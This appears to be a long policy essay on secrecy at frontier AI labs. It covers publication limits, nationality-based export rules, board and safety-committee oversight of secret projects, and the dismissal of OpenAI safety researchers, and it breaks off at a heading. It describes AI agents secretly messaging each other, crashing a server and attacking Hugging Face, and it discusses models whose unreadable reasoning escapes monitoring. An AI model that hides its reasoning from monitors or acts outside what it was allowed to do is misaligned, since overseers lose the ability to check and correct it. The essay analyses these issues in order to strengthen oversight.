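Yann LeCun's departure from Meta is just as hard to attribute to one cause. In September 2025, the changes at FAIR bothered him so much that he told colleagues perhaps he should quit as its chief scientist, two people told The Information. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* says he was also reacting to Meta appointing another chief scientist for its superintelligence labs. He announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. According to The Decoder, he later complained about reporting to Alexandr Wang, who had no research experience, and said, "You don't tell a researcher what to do."

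Publication limits probably added to the frustration at both labs, but they were part of a larger shift from research to products. Anthropic's retention record suggests that freedom inside a lab can make up for limits on publishing. SignalFire credits the company's retention partly to researcher autonomy and open intellectual discussion. SignalFire didn't test that explanation, and Anthropic's rapid growth in value gives employees an obvious reason to stay. If the explanation is right, compartments could drive away more researchers than publication limits do, because they restrict discussion among colleagues.

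### The people who never apply

Counting resignations misses the researchers a policy keeps away. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 qualified researchers, 300 won't work anywhere that stops them from publishing. A secretive lab hires 100 of the other 700, and none of them ever leaves over publication. Nothing in its exit interviews would show that secrecy had lost it any researchers. But about 30 of the 100 ablest researchers in the pool were never available to it, and more than 30 if ability and the wish to publish go together as they did in the life sciences.

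People also sort themselves before they reach the job market. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary and access to resources. The fact that employees at frontier labs tolerate secrecy is therefore weak evidence that academics would.

A lab may still be right to accept this loss. Academic researchers often can't get the computing power for large experiments, and a scientist who wants to study the most capable models has to work where those models are. Interesting work can also make up for lower pay. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* reports that high-ability graduates at start-ups earn roughly 20% less than their peers in established firms, and that people who join start-ups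 value autonomy and cutting-edge technology. Frontier labs can offer both cutting-edge technology and high pay.

Labs also compete for researchers mainly with one another. If every frontier lab restricts publication, a researcher who dislikes the limits can't escape them by moving to another, so no lab would lose staff to a rival over them. Any loss would show up only as people choosing universities, smaller companies or another field.

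### What the rest of the field loses

Other scientists have less published research to draw on even when a lab loses nobody. Miserocchi and colleagues followed 150,000 computer science researchers and found a major shift of AI researchers to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Those who moved published less afterwards. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that this keeps about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year out of the public domain. Akcigit and colleagues also found that researchers publish less after moving to industry, though they patent more.

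Counting missing papers may overstate the loss of discoveries, because some of the papers would have been minor and a company may have put the effort into a useful product. But most of the data predates the restrictions at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, so the loss could be larger now.

Failed experiments are probably the most wasteful results to keep secret. If a lab learns that a promising method doesn't work, and 20 outside groups each have a 10% chance of trying it in a given year, an average of two groups will waste their time on it every year until somebody publishes. The lab may consider that an advantage when the groups work for rivals, but the secrecy is harder to defend when they are university researchers testing a safety technique.

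Delaying publication does less damage than refusing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an eight-month halving time for the computing power needed to reach a given result, which implies a drop of about 40% during a six-month embargo. Competitors then get a somewhat dated method, while scientists can still check the result and build on it. But outsiders working on the same problem will have spent those six months duplicating the work.

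Publication limits could eventually make it harder for labs to recruit. Labs find many recruits through published papers, so when fewer papers come out, they know less about the people they might hire.

### Records of offers and exits

DeepMind could test the effect of its embargo, which applied to generative AI, by comparing exits in that area with exits in robotics before and after the change. Suppose yearly exits rose from 8% to 15% in generative AI and from 8% to 11% in robotics. The embargo could explain at most the extra four percentage points, assuming nothing else held exits down. Rivals were also bidding hardest for language-model researchers, so DeepMind would need the same comparison from a lab that hadn't changed its rules. If exits there rose three points more in generative AI than in robotics, the embargo could explain only one of the four points at DeepMind.

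To measure the effect on recruitment, labs would need to record the pay, shares, computing power and publication terms in every offer they make, along with the candidate's other offers and final choice. Economists could then repeat Stern's comparison for AI researchers. A large lab could also run an experiment, promising a random half of its candidates that it will decide on any paper within 30 days and refuse publication only on security grounds. It would need about 350 offers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of job offers accepted from 60% to 70%.

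None of this would reach people who never apply. Researchers could find them through the author lists of AI conferences and ask them to choose between hypothetical jobs that differ in pay, computing power and freedom to publish. For those who did join, the labs' review records should list every draft, the decision, the time it took and the reason. A lab could then check whether researchers whose papers it blocked were more likely to leave over the next two years than colleagues in the same field whose papers it approved.

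## What happens when security rules turn on nationality?

Publication limits apply to everyone in a lab, but some security rules apply only to foreigners. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, its most capable models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for all customers.

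US officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. They feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

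The order probably wasn't meant to address worries about Anthropic's staff, and it was poorly suited to that purpose. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed. Export law gave the government a quick way to stop a product, and its restrictions are based on nationality. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

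### How showing a file to a colleague becomes an export

Suppose a company may send a technical file to Canada freely but needs a licence to send it to China. Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer in San Francisco can show the file to a Canadian colleague but needs a licence to show it to a Chinese colleague at the next desk. The rule treats permanent residents and refugees as Americans, so it wouldn't have covered the engineer charged over the recorder at OpenAI, whom Mint's *AI national security threat* describes as a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident.

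The June order went well beyond this. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The regulation the department cited concerns particular countries, but the order applied to Canadians and Britons as much as to Chinese citizens. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Lifting the controls left these legal questions open, so another lab could receive a similar letter.

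Labs would have a deemed-export problem even without such orders. A company can restrict access to a controlled file, but a model may produce controlled information when somebody asks the right question. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of testing a model for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, which could release controlled information to whoever runs the test. It recommends that labs log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

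If a role does require a licence, each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while waiting. Chinese citizens have the hardest time because they have no exception comparable to those for citizens of partner countries, and under the separate rules on military technology the government's policy is to refuse their applications. Just Security concludes that a lab may have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests. Those tests are safety work, so the lab would have fewer people to check its models.

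A week before the order, the government's approach had focused more on individuals. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The help offered may include "assisting with personnel vetting", and the passage doesn't mention nationality. According to Just Security, officials had also considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but left the idea out of a June executive order after companies objected.

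### How many researchers come from abroad

The newest figures come from Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, which sampled 10,280 researchers, about 40% of those with papers at a leading AI conference in 2025. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 34.2% of them worked in the United States, down from 46.4% in 2022, while China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6%.

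According to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), 13% of the leading AI researchers in its sample took their first degree in the United States, compared with 57% in China. The United States employed 34.2% of the sample, so even if all of its own graduates had stayed, at least about 60% of the leading researchers working there must have taken their first degree abroad. This is consistent with an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cited by Just Security, that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A 2019 CSET report, *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, put the foreign-born share of graduate students in AI-related fields at around two-thirds.

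These figures overstate how many people a deemed-export rule would affect, because many foreign-born researchers have become citizens or permanent residents. Labs don't publish the citizenship of their staff. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* cites 219 H-1B skilled-worker visa approvals for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, but that count leaves out people on other visas and may include some who have left.

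### The case for screening by nationality

The argument for nationality rules is about what a government can do to its own citizens, and it does not require thinking that Chinese scientists are less honest than American ones. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a researcher whose parents live in China may not feel able to refuse. An American who receives the same request can usually report it without putting relatives in danger.

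The documented thefts give this argument some support. Linwei Ding, who took Google's chip documents while pursuing business in China, is a Chinese citizen, so a rule barring Chinese citizens from that work would have stopped him. According to Mint, Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that a spy needn't steal a whole model, because it is already useful to know what a company is working on and who its partners are. If she is right, screening would have to cover almost every foreign employee, since people learn such things in any office job.

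Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September, says he is 90% sure that both companies already employ Chinese spies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he wants mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in aerospace. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. Coxon worked on training models, which wouldn't ordinarily give him access to counterintelligence findings, so his 90% is better read as a guess about what China would do.

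Even if he is right, exclusion would be very wasteful. Suppose a lab employs 500 Chinese citizens, each equally and independently likely to be a spy, and there is a 90% chance that at least one is. Each person then has about a 0.46% chance of being a spy (1 − 0.1^(1/500)), and the expected number of spies is 2.3. Excluding all 500 would remove about 216 honest researchers for each spy. Someone who thinks a single theft could decide who leads in AI might still accept that loss, but only if Chinese intelligence couldn't recruit someone else.

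### The case against

A lab that employed only citizens could probably still leak secrets. Theodore Hall, who gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb, was an American from New York. But counts of past spies don't show how much nationality matters, because agencies have mostly reserved their most secret jobs for citizens. Most of the spies in those jobs will be citizens whether or not foreigners pose a greater risk.

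Some spies would also lie about who they are. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in share-offering documents filed in 2026, said it had been and would continue to be "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". An impostor can claim any nationality the rule permits, so checking applicants' identities would do more to stop impostors than banning particular nationalities.

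Excluded researchers can also find well-paid work in China. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, says pay there has come fairly close to Silicon Valley's. InfoCom reports that 69% of the researchers in the sample with Chinese first degrees worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, returned to China and co-founded Moonshot AI, which now competes with the American labs. A lab that excluded its current Chinese staff would encourage people who already know its methods to join such companies. A ban on new hires would avoid that problem, but it would send researchers like Yang home sooner.

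Nationality rules also give officials leverage over a company. Hindustan Times quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company's public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". The filing lists this as a possible risk, which isn't evidence that the government has taken such action. But after June 12, a company with many foreign employees has reason to hesitate before criticising the department that decides whether they may use the company's own models.

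### What the China Initiative did to scientists

The best evidence on how people respond to suspicion based on nationality comes from universities. From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade-secret theft for China. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or appointments, even when nobody accused them of stealing anything. The official who ended the programme said that he had found no sign of prejudice in its decisions, but that the programme had created a harmful appearance of bias.

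*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them.

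A single survey can't show how the same people felt before 2018, and those who felt threatened may have been more inclined to answer. This one also coincided with a rise in anti-Asian violence during the pandemic. *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (Lee and Li, 2021) allows a comparison because it surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists of Chinese and other backgrounds. About 42% of the scientists of Chinese descent felt that the US government had racially profiled them, compared with about 9% of the others. General anxiety about politics or the pandemic can't easily explain so large a gap.

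Fewer scientists left than considered leaving. Xie and colleagues also traced the addresses on more than 200 million papers and found a steady increase in Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States to China. Better jobs in China would have caused some of that increase even without prosecutions.

The percentages don't transfer directly to AI companies. Their employees rarely need federal grants, and they expect some secrecy when they take the job. But they handle real trade secrets, so an innocent mistake could look much more suspicious than an omission on a grant form. They also have better-paid alternatives than most professors do. The surveys are good reason to expect that a campaign aimed at one nationality would frighten many honest employees, but they aren't enough to predict how many would resign.

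### Screening people or limiting access

Just Security proposes vetting by role and risk. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and financial ties. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a government security clearance, with continuing checks.

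A lab could instead restrict everyone, whatever their background, by keeping the weights in a secure research environment and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions.

| Person | Exclusion by nationality | Vetting by role and risk | Limits on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Chinese citizen | Loses access | Keeps access after a check | Has the same access as colleagues |
| American spying for money | Gets through | Debts or contacts may raise an alarm | Can't copy the weights alone |
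| Impostor with a false identity | Gets through by claiming a permitted nationality | Identity checks may expose the lie | Can't copy the weights alone |
| Permanent resident whose family a foreign state threatens | Gets through under export rules | May get help, if willing to report the threat | Can't copy the weights alone |

Limits that apply to everyone are the best protection for model weights but do much less to protect training methods, so vetting is most useful for the small group who know the most valuable methods.

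Vetting by risk can turn into vetting by nationality. The military-technology rules that Just Security uses as a model include questions about regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals. A Chinese researcher who visits her parents every year and phones them every week would answer yes to both. Reviewers would need to ask whether anyone has tried to use those ties, and she will tell them only if she can answer honestly without losing the job.

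Government help with background checks could make it harder for researchers to challenge mistakes. California law gives applicants a right to request a copy of some background reports prepared by outside firms, and a counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that this prevents checks for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but if an agency confused a researcher with someone of the same name, the researcher would have no way to correct the mistake. An independent reviewer with access to the file should be able to hear appeals.

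AI companies already do some vetting. Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Anthropic has also recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs watching its own staff, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its superintelligence lab. None of the measures Constantin describes depends on nationality. Coxon says the labs do little vetting. Outsiders can't tell whose description is more accurate without figures on how many people the labs check or turn away.

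### China restricts its own researchers

China has the opposite worry, about what its own researchers might reveal or whom they might join abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. InfoCom reports that newer rules let the government impose exit bans lasting months or years on citizens who break export controls in a way that threatens China's industrial or technological security. These rules are narrower than a travel ban on AI staff, but researchers who aren't sure what counts as a violation may decide not to travel.

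Such limits could discourage some researchers from returning to China, because a Chinese scientist in California might not go home if she might be unable to leave again. China's share of leading researchers has still risen, perhaps because American restrictions deter the same people. Ma writes that more of them are staying in China, probably because of obstacles to entering the United States and better opportunities at home.

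### How to tell whether vetting works

A lab will catch too few real spies to measure how well its vetting works. It could instead hire a security firm to send in test applicants with false identities or undisclosed ties to a foreign government. If the vetting team caught 18 of 20, its estimated detection rate would be 90%, though the true rate could be as low as about 68% because the test is so small. The test would be a weaker measure of how well the lab detects employees whom a foreign service recruits after they join.

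To check for discrimination, the lab could give reviewers invented files that differ only in citizenship, with the same job, travel, debts and family contacts. Suppose the reviewers refused access in 24 of 200 files for Chinese citizens and 8 of 200 for Canadians. That gap would be unlikely to arise by chance, and the lab would have to show that Chinese citizenship itself adds enough risk to justify it.

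The June order may also have produced useful data on the harm exclusion causes. If Anthropic's American staff kept using Mythos 5 between June 12 and June 26, the company could compare how much work they and their foreign colleagues finished before, during and after those two weeks. Over the longer term, it could record how many employees report an approach from a foreign government and how many of them still have the same access a year later.

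## Do safety teams and boards still see what they need?

Security rules can also keep information from the people whose job is to object. A safety team can review only the projects it has heard of, and a board mostly knows what managers tell it. If a lab tells neither about a secret project, it can follow all its review procedures and still leave its riskiest model unreviewed.

A count of completed reviews doesn't show whether the safety team knows about every project. If a lab runs 40 projects and its safety team knows about 36, the team can truthfully report that it has reviewed every project on its list. The four it doesn't know about are unlikely to be typical, because labs hide their most valuable work most carefully, and a model that is unusually good at research is both valuable and risky.

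### One secret project, from approval to use

In a hypothetical case, six researchers find a training method that makes a model much better at AI research, partly by letting it do more of its reasoning in numbers people can't read. Executives approve a secret project to develop the method.

| Decision | Who must know by then | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the project | A safety researcher | Nobody asks how the lab will monitor a model whose reasoning it can't read |
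| Paying for a $200 million training run | The safety researcher and a director | Managers have spent the money before anyone independent can object |
| Testing the model | Testers who know what is new about it | Standard tests find nothing alarming in the written reasoning, and the lab takes that as good news |
| Letting 50 engineers use it | The safety researcher and the board's safety committee | The model is working on the lab's code before anyone has agreed to the risk |
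| Giving it more users or permissions | The same people | The approval covers a system that no longer exists |

The safety researcher is most useful at the start, when the team can still easily try a version of the model that keeps more of its reasoning in text. A director matters most just before the large training run and again before the company uses the model internally. If the committee first hears about the model when the company wants to sell it, the model may already have helped build its successor.

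Internal use should require its own approval because the internal version of a model may be more dangerous than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or start training runs. Developers can also keep changing an internal model without a release date to prompt a new review.

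Apollo Research warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that AI researchers understand internally deployed systems least, because companies may use them entirely out of sight. Among the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, twelve mentioned competition as a reason for companies to keep their best research models internal, and only six mentioned fear of spreading the technology. A lab may therefore say it is keeping a project secret for security when it mainly wants to stay ahead of competitors.

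### What OpenAI's directors weren't told

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within days under a new board. Only one of the four directors who had voted him out, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on.

*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) describes a 2024 interview in which Helen Toner, one of the other three, gave her account. She denied that a technical advance had frightened the board. She said Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. He had also not told them about his role in OpenAI's startup fund, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Board Found Out About the Launch of ChatGPT on Twitter*. Her most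 serious complaint was that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes were working.

Other directors supported parts of this account in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before ChatGPT's release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Tasha McCauley testified about concerns that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Neither was a neutral witness, since Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has children with him, and McCauley lost her seat after the failed dismissal.

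Altman denied at the trial that he was dishonest. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the new board, had already answered the complaint about ChatGPT in 2024, when they wrote that OpenAI had released it as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their explanation makes the omission easier to understand, but it doesn't address the complaint about safety processes. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or security, had caused the dismissal.

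Security concerns explain very little of what the directors weren't told. Advance notice of ChatGPT's launch might have helped a competitor for a few weeks, but directors have a duty to keep such information confidential. Knowing who controlled an investment fund would not have helped anyone steal a model. OpenAI did tell its board about the 2023 breach, in which a hacker took details of its technology from an internal forum, and that information was more sensitive than a launch date. Security can justify withholding some information from directors, but not giving them false information.

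The 2023 crisis therefore suggests that a board which relies on its chief executive for information can miss a great deal even without compartments. It is weaker evidence that compartments keep a board from seeing what it needs. Toner said the decision to dismiss Altman began when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, confided his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever later wrote the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying", though he came to regret his part in the dismissal. The board had a second source because one of its members worked in the lab, and a director without such a colleague would have had more trouble checking what Altman said.

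### What overseers can see and stop

In May 2024, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee that could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members included four directors, one of whom was Altman (OpenAI, 2024). That September, the company made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it authority to delay a release. OpenAI said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

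The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has the right to approve the company's safety and security decisions. It can halt a release even if the model is below OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When making safety and security decisions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

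The committee's right to information is weaker. Kolter may attend the company board's meetings and must receive whatever that board regularly receives, plus anything else it gets about AI safety and security. This right doesn't help him learn about a secret project if managers tell the company board nothing about it. The nonprofit can also claim reasonable access to the company's research, models and staff, and the nonprofit's board has the final say in a dispute. This second right is much more useful, but someone has to know what to ask for.

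Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, found signs that the committee's power to stop a release is real. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. But the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to help it oversee the company. OpenAI also hasn't published the contract that defines the approval right, so outsiders can't tell whether that right covers internal use.

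The attack on Hugging Face is a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but didn't understand why it mattered. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack began on July 11. As of September, the public didn't know whether the committee had heard about any of these warnings. A briefing before each major release wouldn't have covered them, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything.

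Other labs give their overseers different powers. The entries below for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are based on documents from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so some details may have changed.

| Overseer | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Briefings on major releases, and through its chair, what the company board sees | Any release |
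| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, and staff complaints about broken rules | Training or deployment, in decisions shared with the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Notice of some major corporate actions, and consultation on changes to safety policy | No model directly, but it can choose and remove some directors, eventually a majority |
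| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Safety cases for models that reach a danger threshold | Deployment, including some large-scale internal use |
| Meta's senior managers | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Release, or development at the highest risk level |

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer can follow a project closely but is a company executive, and so is less independent than the trustees. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they see much less of its daily work. At Google DeepMind and Meta, the people who run projects and the people who review them all work for the company. Meta's board is an especially weak check because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

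Under Meta's 2025 framework, if a model reaches the highest risk level, the company is supposed to stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. Limiting access is a sensible protection against theft, but it leaves very few people able to notice if development continues. None of the four companies appears to have promised its overseers a complete list of its secret projects.

### Eight members of Congress

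The US government also has to decide how few people can oversee a secret. By law, the president must report covert operations to the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may instead tell only eight members: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee.

A small group can keep a secret, but it is less clear whether it can judge what it hears. In 1944, officials told a handful of congressional leaders about the Manhattan Project to secure its funding, and the secret held. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney after a briefing on a secret warrantless surveillance programme. He felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. The public learned of the programme from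 The New York Times more than two years later.

Oversight can also fail because overseers are told too late. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2014 that the CIA had told the committee's leaders about its harsh interrogation methods only after it had begun using them. Most members learned of them only in September 2006, on the day the president made the programme public. The CIA disputed much of the committee's report. Nancy Pelosi, who had attended an early House briefing, also disagreed with the agency about whether officials had said they were already using waterboarding. A full written record would have made that dispute much easier to settle.

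OpenAI's committee can halt a release, a power that members of Congress don't have over covert operations. But part-time directors without technical staff could easily end up in Rockefeller's position. Congress changed the law in 2010 so that when a president limits a briefing, the other members of the intelligence committees must get at least a general description of the operation. A lab could do the same for its board by telling every director that a secret project exists and what kind of risk it raises, while letting only two or three read the details.

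### How much risk does another reader add?

The security-first objection to outside evaluators is that each one is another person to recruit or hack. This applies to a lab's own reviewers too, but how much risk they add depends on how many people already know the project's secrets. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others. With 60 people on the project, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. Adding two safety researchers, two directors and a technical adviser raises it to about 28%. If the project had only six people, the same five reviewers would raise it from about 3% to 5%.

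The increase is under three percentage points in both cases, but a reviewer's leak could be worse than an engineer's. One reviewer may cover ten secret projects, so a spy who recruited her would learn about all ten. Directors usually have other jobs and may read documents on devices the lab doesn't control. A lab can reduce these risks by assigning different reviewers to different projects and having directors read the material on its premises.

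The lab can also limit what it shows the safety researcher and the directors. In the hypothetical project, the researcher needs to know that the model's reasoning has become unreadable and to run tests on the model. The directors need her findings and the chance to question her without her managers present. None of them needs the full training recipe. Anyone who still objects to including five more people should explain why the lab can trust 50 engineers with the finished model.

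In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked on AI standards for the US government, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. The OpenAI Foundation said he would also be a non-voting observer on the company's board. OpenAI needed another nonprofit director anyway. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement for at least two who don't sit on the company's board, and until then Kolter had been the only one. Christiano's appointment adds someone who can follow the technical argument, though one expert can't replace a staff.

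### What an outsider could ask

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish how it defines safety and security decisions, what resources the committee has, and how it learned of incidents. Several other facts would help outsiders judge any lab, without revealing a training method:

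- how many secret projects it has, and how many have a safety reviewer who can block the next step
- how many days after approval each reviewer joined
- how many requests for information managers refused, and how many of those refusals they justified by security
- how many full-time staff work for the board's safety committee and don't report to the company's managers
- how often the committee has delayed or stopped a model, with internal use counted separately
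- how long after the first warning the committee heard about each serious incident
- what share of the lab's computing power went to projects that a safety reviewer had seen.

The last figure would be the hardest to fake, because chips are expensive and a lab already records who uses them. If the projects on the safety team's list account for 92% of the computing power, the committee can ask what used the other 8%. An outside evaluator could check the records without learning what any project does. A small project, such as retraining a model to remove its safeguards, wouldn't show up in the figure, so the lab would also need to log every new version of its most capable models.

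## Can leaks be investigated without silencing warnings?

Directors and outside evaluators often learn what to ask from an employee who has seen a problem. But to explain the problem, the employee may have to describe secret work, and a company looking for a leak may then treat her as a suspect. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after a leak investigation. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny leaking anything and believe they lost their jobs for pressing the company on safety.

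### The reasoning they wanted to keep readable

The suspected leak concerned how OpenAI's newest models reason. Since late 2024, labs have built models that work through a problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. People and monitoring software can read these steps and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's staff used chains of thought to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

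Having to reason in text may also limit a model. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). A layer with 10,000 two-byte numbers could hold up to 160,000 bits, though a model wouldn't use all of that. A design that passed more of those numbers from one step to the next might reason better, but people couldn't simply read its reasoning, which researchers call "neuralese".

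Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that labs should preserve readable reasoning. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with him.

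A proposal like this is hard to write without revealing something useful to competitors. Companies can't agree to avoid a design unless they know roughly what it is, and a rival that hears a leading lab is worried about it may conclude that the design works.

### From a news report to three dismissals

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

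Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

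Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, so Korbak had a work reason to talk to him. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

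Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes its reason for dismissing Wang harder to understand.

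On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said the company's handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models.

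OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the researchers that keeping models monitorable would require an industry-wide commitment.

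### What remains unproven

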